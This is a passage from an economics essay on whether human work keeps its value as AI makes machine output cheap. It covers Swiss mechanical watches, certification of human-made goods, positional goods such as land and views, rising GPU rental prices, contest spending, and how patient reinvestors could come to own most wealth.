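| Watches exported a year | more than 80 million, including loose movements | less than half as many | 15 million |

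The recovery came from higher prices. In 2000, Switzerland exported about 30 million watches, and its watch industry's exports were worth roughly 10 billion francs. By 2024, it exported half as many watches, but the industry's exports were worth 26 billion francs. Mechanical watches made up about a third of the watches exported but more than four fifths of their value.

In *Technology Reemergence* (2019), Ryan Raffaelli of Harvard Business School argues that mechanical watches recovered because makers and collectors changed what the watches were for. The industry could no longer sell them as the best way to tell the time, so it began to sell them as craftsmanship, heritage and a mark of status. Collectors had started to bid for old mechanical watches at auction, which showed that demand hadn't disappeared. In the early 1980s Jean-Claude Biver and a partner bought the dormant brand Blancpain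 and advertised that it had never made a quartz watch and never would. Meanwhile, the Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch, kept Swiss factories busy.

Mechanical watches are a better precedent for Imas's argument than diamonds. The Swiss industry now employs about four times as many people per watch as it did before the crisis, although the older watch count includes movements without cases. Customers could buy a cheaper, more accurate alternative, but enough of them paid more for a watch that took more work to make.

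However, a mechanical watch is not necessarily handmade. Rolex makes about a million a year, by analysts' estimates, and machines cut most of the parts. Its customers pay for the mechanism and the brand, and much of the money goes to the brand's owners. The recovery took decades, too long to help most of the 60,000 or so people who had lost their jobs. Watches are a famous case because the industry recovered, whereas slide rules and typewriters have collectors but no industry of comparable size.

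### When origin is worth paying for

Natural diamonds have an origin, and mechanical watches a mechanism, that cheap substitutes lack, but only the watches became more expensive. An original keeps its price only if buyers care about its origin, can verify it, and can't easily get more originals.

Most American couples now don't care enough about a diamond's geological origin to pay for it. Some prefer the copy, since 40% of those in the survey said it was important that the stone was lab-grown. According to Switzer, an Australian financial site, a diamond used to combine a distinctive look, an origin in the ground, apparent scarcity and a high price. Buyers didn't have to choose among these until laboratories offered the look without the rest.

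Supply explains much of the difference between diamonds and watches. One natural diamond is a close substitute for another of the same grade, so a seller trying to keep the price up has to compete with every other mine and dealer. Rolex is the only company that can make its watches, and it can decide how many to make.

Art is the extreme case. Adler (2023), in *Artificial Authenticity*, describes a neon sculpture by Glenn Ligon that the Whitney Museum in New York wanted to borrow from London. It was wired for British voltage, so the museum had the Brooklyn workshop that made the original build an exact copy, and showed that instead. Outside the exhibition, such a copy would be worth only as much as a neon sign, while an authentic Ligon has sold for almost $4 million. Adler argues that copies often increase people's desire for the original. That seems to be true of unique works by famous artists,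 but cheap copies did not have this effect on one-carat diamonds.

She also shows that verification can be fragile, since a supposed Warhol can be worth nothing or millions of dollars depending on whose definition of "real" buyers accept.

### Human involvement as a status good

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict that machines will make most measurable work nearly free, and that much of what people then compete for will be status. They expect human involvement to become a luxury of the kind Veblen described, with proof that a person took part in making something becoming a status symbol. In their view, the inefficiency of live theatre or a hand-knitted scarf is an advantage, since people pay for such things because nobody can produce them at scale.

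But a hand-knitted scarf isn't rare in the way a Rolex is, because millions of people can knit. A certificate that a person made the scarf would distinguish it from factory scarves, but not from other hand-knitted ones. As with paid company, competition would keep the price low unless buyers wanted a particular person's work.

Paying extra for human work is different from wanting it more because it is expensive, which economists call a Veblen effect. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, predict that some human work will show this effect. But they acknowledge that nobody has systematically documented it for human-made goods in markets full of AI products. The experiments they cite show only that people value things more when a label names a human maker.

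Diamonds don't supply the missing evidence, even though they are a textbook status good. De Beers sold more stones when it cut its prices. It sells to dealers, who may just have been restocking, but JCK (2026) also reports that American specialist jewellers' sales of lab-grown jewellery rose 24% in a year while prices were falling.

### How could anyone certify human work?

Gem laboratories such as GIA (2024) can identify lab-grown diamonds because a stone's growth leaves traces in it. A finished essay may contain no reliable trace of who wrote it, and AI-text detectors make mistakes. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want certificates to cover the process as well as the product. Existing "content credentials" can record how someone edited a picture and whether they used AI, in a form that is hard to alter. But they don't establish whether a person made the important decisions. A better certificate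 would record who wrote the work, who only reviewed it, who is liable for mistakes, and which stages a machine carried out.

Catalini and colleagues would use cryptography, much as Bitcoin does to keep its coins scarce, to make signatures hard to forge and records hard to change. But Bitcoin only tracks coins that exist in its own records. A scarf exists outside them, so a real person with a valid digital identity could still sign something that a machine had made.

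Certifiers would also have to decide how much machine help to allow. A watch can be labelled "Swiss made" only if at least 60% of its manufacturing costs arise in Switzerland. A similar rule for human work may not satisfy buyers. In Mandel and Imas's auctions, as McGurk and Khachaturov describe them, even slight AI involvement reduced a picture's value disproportionately. If buyers want no AI at all, a certifier might have to watch the artist work all day. McGurk and Khachaturov reject such surveillance and propose checking only as much of the process as the claim requires.

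Suppose a handmade bowl costs $30 more to produce than a machine-made one, and buyers would pay $50 more for it if they were sure it was handmade. If some of the bowls labelled handmade are fakes, buyers will pay a premium of roughly $50 multiplied by the fraction that are genuine. When 90% are genuine, the label adds $45 to the price, which more than covers the extra $30. When only half are, it adds $25, and honest potters lose money on the extra work. They then stop making bowls, the genuine fraction falls further, and eventually the label adds nothing to the price.

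To prevent this, false labels have to be unprofitable once we include the risk of getting caught. The larger the premium for human work, the stricter the checks have to be. McGurk and Khachaturov expect buyers to rely at first on makers they know personally, and formal certifiers to appear as imitations improve. Some work needs no certificate. At a concert, for example, the audience can see the musicians, although it can't tell whether they are miming.

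Checks cost money, and a workshop that sells 50 bowls a year can spread the cost over far fewer sales than a luxury brand can. Carers and other low-paid workers, whose work may be the most human of all, face the same problem. This is why McGurk and Khachaturov call certification "labor infrastructure" and want workers to help design it. They also want workers to be able to take their certificates with them. If a sales platform owned a potter's certificates, the potter would lose them by leaving, and the platform could keep much of the premium.

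Even if the certificate worked perfectly, they think human work could sell at high prices but support few livelihoods, because the strongest demand would come from rich buyers and from institutions that need someone to be accountable. Swiss watchmaking is about as successful as a revived craft can be and sells to rich people all over the world, but it employs only about 65,000 people.

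## Land, views and places at the top

Rolex could choose to make more watches, but a town with ten houses on the seafront can't add many more, however good its machines are. Similarly, only one person can be the richest in the world. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), Fred Hirsch argued that such positional goods matter more as a society gets richer, because growth can supply most other things.

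*Social Limits to Growth* defines positional goods as "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or liable to get worse with crowding, in a passage that Donald Hirsch quotes in *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*. The supply of beaches and city-centre land is physically limited. A summary of the book's chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* also mentions social limits on distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions, which growth cannot give to everyone who wants them.

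Engineers can ease the physical limits on land and views by draining marshes, building taller towers or running faster trains to the edge of the city. Places in a ranking stay scarce, however, because one person can move up only if another moves down. People can invent new rankings, such as new sports with their own champions, but if a country already has a hundred sports, being champion of the least popular one probably brings little fame.

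Schools are a mixed case. If machines gave every child an excellent teacher, parents who want the best school for its teaching would have less reason to compete for a place, but those who want its prestige would compete as hard as before, at least while universities and employers still cared about it.

### Ten houses with a view

Suppose a town has 100 families and ten houses with a sea view. Each family would pay up to a fifth of its yearly income for the view, on top of the rent for an ordinary house. The ten richest families get the houses, but they have to outbid the eleventh richest, which earns $100,000 a year and would pay up to $20,000 of it for the view. The extra rent for a view is therefore about $20,000 a year.

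Machines then make every family ten times as rich, while ordinary goods cost the same as before. The eleventh family now earns $1 million and would pay $200,000 a year for one of the houses. The same ten families still get the houses, with the same views, but each pays $180,000 more a year. The owners collect an extra $1.8 million a year without building anything new.

The higher price of views cancels out any gain in views, but after paying it, each of the ten families still has ten times as much money left as before. Gershuny's main objection to Hirsch's book, in *Standing on each other's shoulders?* (1978), was that it overlooked this kind of gain. He read Hirsch as claiming that growth only pushes up the price of scarce positional goods, and called the claim fallacious. Timothy Lee, in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), accepts that Americans can't all have a holiday home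 in the Hamptons or send their children to Harvard, but he finds Hirsch's conclusions needlessly gloomy.

How much of the town's income goes to the owners of the view depends on what else people can do with their money.

| | What a view is worth to a family | Extra rent per house | Share of the town's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 20% of income | $20,000 | 3.3% |
| After, if new goods compete with the view | 2% of income | $20,000 | 0.3% |
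| After, if tastes stay in proportion | 20% of income | $200,000 | 3.3% |
| After, if people tire of other goods | 50% of income | $500,000 | 8.3% |

Landowners, much like people who sell human services, gain if buyers tire of machine-made goods and lose if better ones keep appearing. In his Forethought essay, Trammell uses this similarity to challenge the case for a high labour share. If scarcity is enough to attract spending, beaches and historical artefacts could attract it just as well as singers.

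The example also assumes that all incomes rise together. If only the 20 families who own machines got richer, they would outbid everyone else for all ten houses. A well-paid worker who used to rent one of the houses might afford many more machine-made goods than before, but could no longer afford a house with a view.

### How much do people care about rank?

The families in the example may just like looking at the sea. People may also want such a house partly because others don't have one, which is also partly why the bidders wanted exclusive T-shirts. Researchers often study this motive by asking people to choose between two imaginary worlds.

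For *Is more always better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between pairs of imagined worlds. In one pair, they could earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both worlds. About half chose the lower income. Position mattered most for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for holidays.

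In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), the economist Robert Frank uses two questions of this kind to argue that rich societies waste money on competition. The first asks people to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. He reports that most pick the smaller house. The second asks them to choose between four weeks of holiday where others have six and two weeks where others have one, and he says most pick the four weeks.

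Frank concludes that people spend too much on houses and take too little time off. He compares this to an arms race. Each family works longer to afford a bigger house than its neighbours, the neighbours do the same, and they all end up with bigger houses, less leisure and the same rank as before.

Families can compete for housing without envying each other, because in the United States where they live largely determines which public schools their children can attend. Frank points out that if a middle-income family doesn't keep up with what others spend on housing, its children will go to below-average schools. He also thinks spending by the rich leads each group below them to build bigger houses to keep up with the group just above it. The median new house grew from less than 1,600 square feet in 1980 to more than 2,100 in 2001, an increase of over 30%, while the median earner's income rose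 by only about 15%. Cheaper mortgages could also explain some of the growth in house size.

In his two questions, though, choosing the smaller house takes less concern about rank than choosing the shorter holiday. Suppose people's satisfaction is what they have minus γ times what others have on average, where γ measures how much they care about comparison. With the smaller house, they give up 1,000 square feet but their neighbours have 4,000 fewer, so they choose it if γ is above 0.25. With the shorter holiday, they give up two weeks and others have five fewer, so they choose it only if γ is above 0.4. Someone with a γ of 0.3 for both would pick the smaller house and the longer holiday, as most people do, without caring more about rank in housing than in holidays.

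In *Levels and Subjects*, Mageli (2021) set the same threshold of 0.33 for every good in a survey of 1,119 Americans. She also added a third world, in which people have the same as everyone else. The SAT in the table is an American university admissions test.

| | More, but others have even more | Less, but more than others | Less, and the same as others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 27% | 55% | 19% |
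| Income | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| House size | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Paid holiday | 42% | 25% | 34% |

Only a quarter of the respondents gave up floor space to be ahead of others, about the same proportion as gave up holidays. This counts against Frank's contrast between the two. But another 38% gave up floor space to be equal to others, so most people cared how their house compared, even if many only wanted to avoid falling behind. Earlier surveys quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* found people more concerned about rank for houses and cars than for holidays and insurance, so whether people care more about rank for houses than for holidays seems to depend on how researchers ask.

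If people cared more about rank as they got richer, that would matter for an automated economy. Mageli found weak evidence of this for income. At the lowest income level, 40% chose to be ahead, and 45% did when the sums were four times as large. For SAT scores, however, the proportion fell as the scores rose. The highest income offered was also only $8,000 a month, and nobody had to give up any real money.

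House prices avoid that last problem. *The Value of Vertical Status* (Ben-Shahar, Deng and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 55,000 sales of flats in central Vancouver. It compared flats on the same floor in buildings of different heights, adjusting for each flat's size and amount of open view. A tenth-floor flat sold for about 3.5% more in a 20-storey building than in a 40-storey one. Going from the bottom of a building to the top added about 8% to the price, or C$92,900, on top of what the height and view were worth.

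Some of the 8% may not be payment for status. People on the top floor hear no footsteps overhead, and developers may give those flats better kitchens. Two smaller studies that Ben-Shahar and colleagues cite, of offices in Amsterdam and of homes in New York and Rotterdam, found no statistically significant effect. Even if all of the 8% is for status, most of a flat's price is for other things.

New houses can also make the neighbours less happy with their own. Bellet (2024), in *The McMansion effect*, combined three decades of surveys with the locations of three million American suburban houses, and found that owners became less satisfied with their homes when someone built very large ones nearby. According to Erasmus School of Economics' *Comparison is the thief of joy, the case of bigger houses*, the satisfaction people get from moving to a larger house largely disappears if nearby houses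 are larger still. If robots make building cheap, everyone could have a much bigger house and feel little better about it. They might then spend more on land, since extra rooms don't improve a house's location.

### House prices and farmland

Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger collected house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012 in *No Price Like Home* (2017). Adjusted for inflation, prices were about the same in the mid-twentieth century as in the late nineteenth, then rose steeply. Knoll and her colleagues attribute about 80% of the increase since the Second World War to land prices and the rest to building costs.

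The rise since the war fits the story of the ten houses, but the decades before the war don't, because incomes and populations grew then too without a similar rise. A likely reason is that railways, trams and cars brought much more cheap land within reach of city jobs. By the later twentieth century most of that gain had been made, and many cities had tightened their planning rules. Some of what buyers now pay for land is for permission to build on it, and a government could make that permission less scarce without any new technology.

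By contrast, farming has shrunk to a very small share of GDP, and the rent on farmland is only part of that share. In the early nineteenth century, David Ricardo expected landlords to take a growing share of income as a rising population had to farm worse and worse soil. Instead, each acre came to yield far more food. Trammell treats this as a typical case of people finding substitutes for something expensive.

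Farmland was easier to economize on because people wanted the food and didn't care how much land it took. Someone who wants to live by the sea, or next door to a sister, cares about the place itself. Machines might still provide substitutes, such as a screen that looks exactly like a window onto a beach, and some people would accept them. But others will insist on the real beach, just as some will insist on a human therapist.

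### Would AI raise the value of city land?

People pay to live in cities partly to be near jobs and partly to be near other people. AI could greatly reduce the value of being near jobs without affecting the value of being near people. Suppose a family pays $30,000 a year for a city flat, of which $10,000 covers the building, $14,000 is for a short trip to work and $6,000 is for being close to friends, restaurants and concerts. If machines take over the family's work and nothing else changes, the flat is worth $16,000 a year to them. If the family also becomes three times as rich and would pay three times as much to be close to friends, restaurants and concerts, it is worth $28,000 a year, almost as much as before.

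Robotaxis might lower city rents, as the railways did, by making it easier to live further out. But they could also congest the roads, and land near the most convenient places would then keep some of its advantage.

In Trammell's interview with Patel, both were pessimistic about ordinary housing. Patel pointed out that the average American's wealth is mostly a house, or, as Trammell put it, "part of a house". A suburban house is of little use for making or running AI. Its land is valuable because other people are nearby, and Patel doubts that this will matter much to production in future. Trammell added that the rich won't bid up the price of ordinary houses either. Homeowners might therefore gain neither from the growth of the machine economy nor from competition among the people who own it.

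If fewer people have to live near a job, more of them can choose a place because they like it. Prices could then fall in commuter suburbs and rise in places like the centre of Paris. The overall effect on land values is unclear.

Imas told Patel that a tax on the value of land wouldn't raise enough for the programmes that people displaced by AI might need, because the land under ordinary houses would not be a main source of wealth. The writer Henry George proposed in the nineteenth century that governments should raise their money from such a tax, which would not count the buildings on the land. Economists have long liked the idea because landowners can't respond by making less land.

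He gave no figures, and "enough" could mean different things. In the town with ten sea views, if a view is still worth a fifth of income after the machines arrive, a tax that took all of the extra rent would raise $2 million, or $20,000 for each family. That is only 3.3% of the new average income, but it is a third of what an average family used to live on and would help a family with no other income. A land tax also raises more when landowners collect more, so it would be a reasonable precaution even if Imas turns out to be right.

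### Showing off when everything is free

A society could spend a large part of its income on views, low-number licence plates and old paintings without creating much work. A landlord with a sea view doesn't need to hire anyone. The plates are an even purer case. When someone buys one from another driver, the money goes to the previous owner. *Positional competition*, a thesis on what people pay for these plates, calls them perfect positional goods because they do nothing that an ordinary plate doesn't do and the numbers show exactly who is ahead.

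In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) think that the desire for status will keep people employed. They imagine that everyone eventually has a machine that makes any product for free. Prada sells an €870 trainer that is no better to walk in than a much cheaper shoe, but it shows that the wearer can afford it. Once anyone can have a perfect pair for free, the shoes no longer show wealth. If people still want to display their rank, they need something the machine can't make, and Alfano and Maffettone expect them to turn to goods and services that take up other people's time.

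They already see signs of this in the market for handmade furniture and clothes. One British shirtmaker will embroider a customer's initials on a factory-made shirt, apparently so that it looks handmade.

The claim that free goods lose their power to impress is convincing. Other people's time would also be a good way to show wealth. If there is one worker for each person, the average person can command only one person's worth of work, no matter how many machines there are, so anyone with a staff of 30 must be much richer than average.

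But people could still impress others with things other than a staff. Alfano and Maffettone themselves give Van Gogh's paintings as an example of something growth can't multiply. If machine-made goods were free, people would divide their spending between human time and things like paintings and land, and nothing in the argument suggests that most of it would go to human time. A rich host could impress guests with 30 waiters or with a house on the cliff, but only the money spent on waiters would go to wages.

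The argument also depends on the waiters being recognisably human. Alfano and Maffettone accept that it fails if the machine can copy people, since human time would then no longer be scarce. Even a robot that guests couldn't tell from a person might weaken the argument, much as fake handmade bowls would hurt potters. They also accept that some people's time would be worth far more than others'. A host who wants to impress guests would rather hire a famous chef than three unknown ones.

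### Status from owning things

Trammell agrees that the rich will compete at first by bidding up the price of scarce things, including human labour. In his Forethought essay, he argues that they can also compete by investing. People often accept a lower return to own a football club, a racehorse, a newspaper or a famous hotel. He thinks status was surely part of the reason that Elon Musk founded SpaceX and Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin. In its purest form, this competition is for a higher place on the list of the world's richest people.

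Some of these investments employ people because they are human. A football club needs human players because its fans don't want robots. A rocket company, however, needs people only until machines can build both the rockets and more machines. After that, its owner's drive to stay ahead creates work only for machines.

Trammell expects competition over who owns the most capital to win in the long run, because people who spend their money on an entourage have less left to invest. He thinks two people competing this way could in principle be enough to bring the labour share down to zero.

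To see how long that might take, suppose two rivals together start with 1% of all income and reinvest nearly everything, so their income grows by 10% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. After about 70 years, they would receive half of all income. Everyone else could still spend the same share of their income on human services, but these services would be a shrinking part of the economy.

Seventy years is longer than most people have to run a business empire, and Imas and Patel disagreed about what happens when the owner dies. Imas told Patel that people usually accumulate wealth because they want others to admire them, and that the great industrialists of the past went on to build libraries and buy things. He thought few people want to accumulate wealth for its own sake. If he is right, wealth is a way to get other people's attention, and even someone who owned a trillion robots would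 need people to impress.

That may well be true, but attention isn't the same as paid work. Most people who admire a billionaire have never received money from one. Mark Zuckerberg has hired martial arts instructors, and dancers for his wife's birthday, as Patel mentioned, but most of his fortune remains in Meta shares. He could spend much more of it on parties, but he prefers to let Meta build data centres.

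Patel answered that the libraries' founders were running out of time. Trammell said that great fortunes had failed to take over the economy in the past because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. That might change if people lived much longer, or set up trusts that kept reinvesting after their deaths. Imas expected the return on capital to fall once most people had enough machine-made goods, which would encourage the rich to spend more. But that would have little effect on someone who wanted to own more than a rival. Imas accepted that if wealth became concentrated enough, a few such people could outweigh everyone else's tastes, unless something else, such as an inheritance tax, broke up their fortunes.

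## Computing power and contests: machine-made goods that may stay scarce

Factories add to the world's computing power every day, whereas a town can't add many sea views. By the logic of the two-good economy, computing should become so plentiful that it accounts for hardly any of people's spending, and for decades that seemed to be happening. In his interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel said that the number of transistors, the tiny switches inside chips, has grown at least a trillionfold. He also cited economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling.

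A popular version of Moore's law holds that the price of computing halves every 18 months. Since prices follow marginal utility, Trammell restated it as "every 18 months, the value of computation halves." Spending on computing therefore stays level only if people buy twice as much every 18 months, and each new use is worth less than the last.

### Old chips that cost more to rent

Some computing has recently become more expensive. AI companies rent many of their chips by the hour, including Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. The H100's rent fell at first, as one would expect for an ageing chip. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) quotes an index that dropped from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. One-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025 but had risen to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아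 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports a rate of $3.28 in early September, up 22% in a month. On 28 November, renting an H100 cost $2.95 an hour and renting Nvidia's much newer B300 cost $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

These figures come from different indices, so small differences between them mean little. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), for example, reports that in mid-October an index of actual deals stood at $2.74 while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Patel's claim in June that an H100 cost more to rent than three years earlier may be true of some contracts, but SemiAnalysis found customers renewing two- and three-year-old contracts at exactly the original rate. Even an unchanged rent is remarkable, because the H100 now competes with two newer generations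 of chips.

Some old chips have lost value. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised rents from October 2024 to November 2026. The median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released between 2020 and 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for those released before 2020.

The main reason for the recovery is that people found new uses for chips. SemiAnalysis points to AI agents that write software over many steps, and to tools that generate images and video. Suppose there are 100 chips, 60 uses worth $5 an hour each and 60 uses worth $2. The chips serve all of the $5 uses and 40 of the $2 uses, and competition from the $2 users still without chips keeps the rent at $2. If someone then invents 50 uses worth $6 an hour, these and the $5 uses take all the chips. The rent rises to $5 because giving up a chip now means losing a $5 use instead of a $2 one. If factories then make another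 50 chips, the rent falls back to $2.

Rents therefore depend on whether new uses arrive faster than new chips. The investor Tunguz notes that the rent on Nvidia's B200 more than doubled over six weeks in spring 2026, and that its jumps since September 2025 came around the launch of major AI models. The timing fits the idea that new uses push up rents but doesn't prove it, because supply was also tight.

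### Supply grows fast, but demand may grow faster

The supply of computing has kept growing. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But newer chips are better suited to running AI agents. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

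Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the supply of computing power with demand, measuring both in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. For a model of fixed size, the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. The demand figure is highly uncertain because it relies on proxies such as Google's token counts, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are. Companies can respond to a shortage by moving ordinary users to smaller models, which keep getting better.

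AI can get cheaper even as chip rents rise. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any other transformative technology, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and answers 1,000 questions in that time, at 0.2 cents each. If better software lets it answer 10,000 questions an hour and the rent rises to $3, each answer costs 0.03 cents and the chip's owner earns 50% more.

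Total spending on computing has soared as the number of chips has grown and chip rents have held steady or risen. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI cites a Federal Reserve estimate that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40% of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. For now, demand for computing resembles demand for coal in nineteenth-century Britain more than demand for food. But a few years of rising spending can't show whether people will still find valuable uses for computing when there is a thousand times as much of it.

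### What limits the number of chips

An AI chip needs advanced silicon, fast memory, and packaging that joins the two. It also needs a building with enough electricity and cooling. A shortage of any of these can hold up the rest. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 some memory prices were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs rose, so some firms delayed or abandoned new data centres, which made chips even scarcer.

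Electricity is another limit. By early 2026, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, which would draw over 10 gigawatts even without the rest of the data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Tunguz records that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in October 2025 that he might have chips in storage and no finished building to plug them into. In February 2026, Intel's chief executive saw no relief until 2028.

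Most of these limits are temporary, though removing them takes years and a lot of money. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Until the new factories open, the owners of existing chips collect high rents. After that, competition should push rents towards the cost of making and running a chip, unless demand has grown again.

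Land, minerals and sites for power plants are harder to expand. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, much less than in the distant past. They expect this share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually cover the planet, which would leave only a small share even for the owners of machines. But they think resources' share could stay low for a long time before that.

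Spending on computing still supports a good deal of human work. Trammell told Patel that about half of what Americans spend on computers and electronics ends up as workers' pay when the whole supply chain is counted. Growth in computing's share of spending will reduce labour's share of income much more once machines can also run the mines, factories and power stations.

### Three kinds of contest

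Computing keeps its value if people keep finding new uses for it, but contest goods can keep theirs without new uses because each buyer is trying to stay ahead of a rival. Trammell's Forethought essay includes beauty products and campaigns to spread religious or political ideas among contest goods, along with weapons, cybersecurity, lawsuits and advertising.

Suppose two companies are fighting a lawsuit over $100 million, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal spending. If both spend $10 million, each has a 50% chance. Spending another $1 million would raise a company's chance to 11/21, or 52.4%. That increase is worth about $2.4 million, so both have a reason to spend more. They stop at $25 million each, because spending another $1 million would then raise a company's expected winnings by slightly less than $1 million.

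If AI then cuts the price of an hour of legal work from $500 to $50, each company can buy 500,000 hours for its $25 million instead of 50,000. Neither can safely buy less, because its rival would pull ahead. They end up buying ten times as much legal work for the same money, with the same chances of winning. Both would be better off if they could agree to spend nothing.

This result depends on how extra spending affects the chance of winning. The table uses invented numbers to compare Trammell's three cases. Society at first spends $100 on a contest good and $900 on everything else. The supply of the contest good then grows, while spending on everything else stays at $900.

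| What decides the contest | Price after a tenfold rise in supply | Expenditure share at first | After a 10-fold rise | After a 100-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's share of total spending | Falls to a tenth | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Other factors, once both sides have spent enough | Falls to a hundredth | 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| The biggest spender always wins | Stays the same | 10% | 53% | 92% |

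Trammell considers the first case a natural middle ground. Advertising may fit it if companies mostly compete for one another's customers. Lawsuits could move to the second case if, once both sides have excellent lawyers, the outcome depends on the evidence. Cybersecurity could too, if defenders could make software so secure that further attacks were useless.

His example of the third case is war. In a small conflict, luck and skill sometimes let the weaker side win. With enormous automated armies, luck might average out and the larger force might win almost every time. An extra weapon that put a country just ahead would then be as valuable with a million weapons on each side as with a thousand, so military spending could keep rising as a share of income.

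The value of the prize limits spending on a contest. A company fighting over $100 million has no good reason to spend more than that, however decisive the spending is. A contest can take nearly all of a country's income only if the country stands to lose nearly everything, which may be true of a war for survival but not of most lawsuits. The share in the first case stays at 10% only if the prizes grow with the economy. Treaties and caps on legal fees can also reduce contest spending without any change in technology.

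A steady share for contest goods would keep the labour share below 100% but wouldn't drive it to zero. The third case could drive it to zero if machines supplied the weapons. If armies or courts still required human soldiers or lawyers, some of the money would go to those soldiers and lawyers.

### Buyers who never have enough

Some people might want ever more machine output without trying to beat anyone. Trammell mentions people who want to live much longer or expand what their brains can experience. Patel's example is Elon Musk, who talks about building launch systems on the moon. Others want political or religious influence. This is closer to a contest, because rivals can cancel out each other's efforts.

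Trammell's clearest example is a total utilitarian, someone who thinks the best world is the one with the most wellbeing in total. Suppose engineers learn to make artificial minds that are truly happy, and one unit of machine output creates one such mind. A utilitarian may value the billionth mind as much as the first. Trammell adds this to the utility function from the two-good economy:

u = αpK + 10(1 - e^(-(1-p)K)) + (1 - e^-L)

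As before, K is machine output and L is human labour. The utilitarian uses a fraction p of the machine output to create minds, and α is how much she values each mind.

If α is 0.1, she consumes about 4.6 units of machine output herself. Consuming another unit would add less than 0.1 to her utility, so she uses the rest to create minds. The marginal utility of machine output therefore never falls below 0.1. The table shows what happens if everyone has these tastes and L stays at 1.

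| Machine output per person (K) | Labour share in the original example | Labour share if people also create happy minds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 42% |
| 10 | 99% | 27% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.4% |

In the last row of the table, people enjoy concerts as much as ever, but concerts make up a tiny part of spending because nobody tires of creating minds. Few people today have this taste for creating minds, and nobody knows whether artificial minds could be happy. The example would matter little if the utilitarians always stayed a small part of the economy.

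AI systems could also be the buyers if they came to own property. Patel argued that firms and AIs that reinvest most of what they earn would outgrow those that spend it on human services. Imas agreed that he had no reason to expect an independent AI to prefer dealing with humans.

### How a patient saver comes to own almost everything

Suppose Mia and Tom each own $100 of machines and neither of them works. The machines earn 10% a year after the cost of replacing those that wear out. Mia wants to explore the universe, so she reinvests 90% of her income and spends the rest on machine-made goods. Tom reinvests half of his income and spends a quarter on human services and a quarter on machine-made goods. Mia's wealth grows by 9% a year and Tom's by 5%.

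| Years | Mia's share of their wealth | Share of their combined income spent on human services |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 25 | 72% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 87% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.6% |

After a century, Tom is about 130 times as rich as when he started. His tastes are the same, and he spends about 130 times as much on human services. But Mia is more than 5,000 times as rich, and almost everything she buys is a machine. What counts as scarce in their small economy depends mostly on what she wants.

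Trammell and Patel explain why this didn't happen in the past. Machines needed workers to operate them, and a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated more capital, each unit earned less and workers could charge more to operate it. They compare this to people who own wells in a desert. One owner can earn more by digging another well, but if they all dig enough wells, the price of water falls so far that their combined income falls too. Once robots can operate the other machines, a shortage of workers no longer holds back the return on capital.

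The rich may also earn higher returns. Private firms, which most small investors can't buy into, now hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. If Mia earned 12% while Tom still earned 10%, she would own 94% of their wealth after 50 years.

But how fast this happens depends heavily on the return. Mia reaches 87% in 50 years at a 10% return, but she would need more than 230 years if machines wore out so fast that both people earned only 2%. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes Trammell and Patel's conclusions and lists how fast equipment wears out among the questions that the debate has failed to separate.

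### Death, falling returns and admiration

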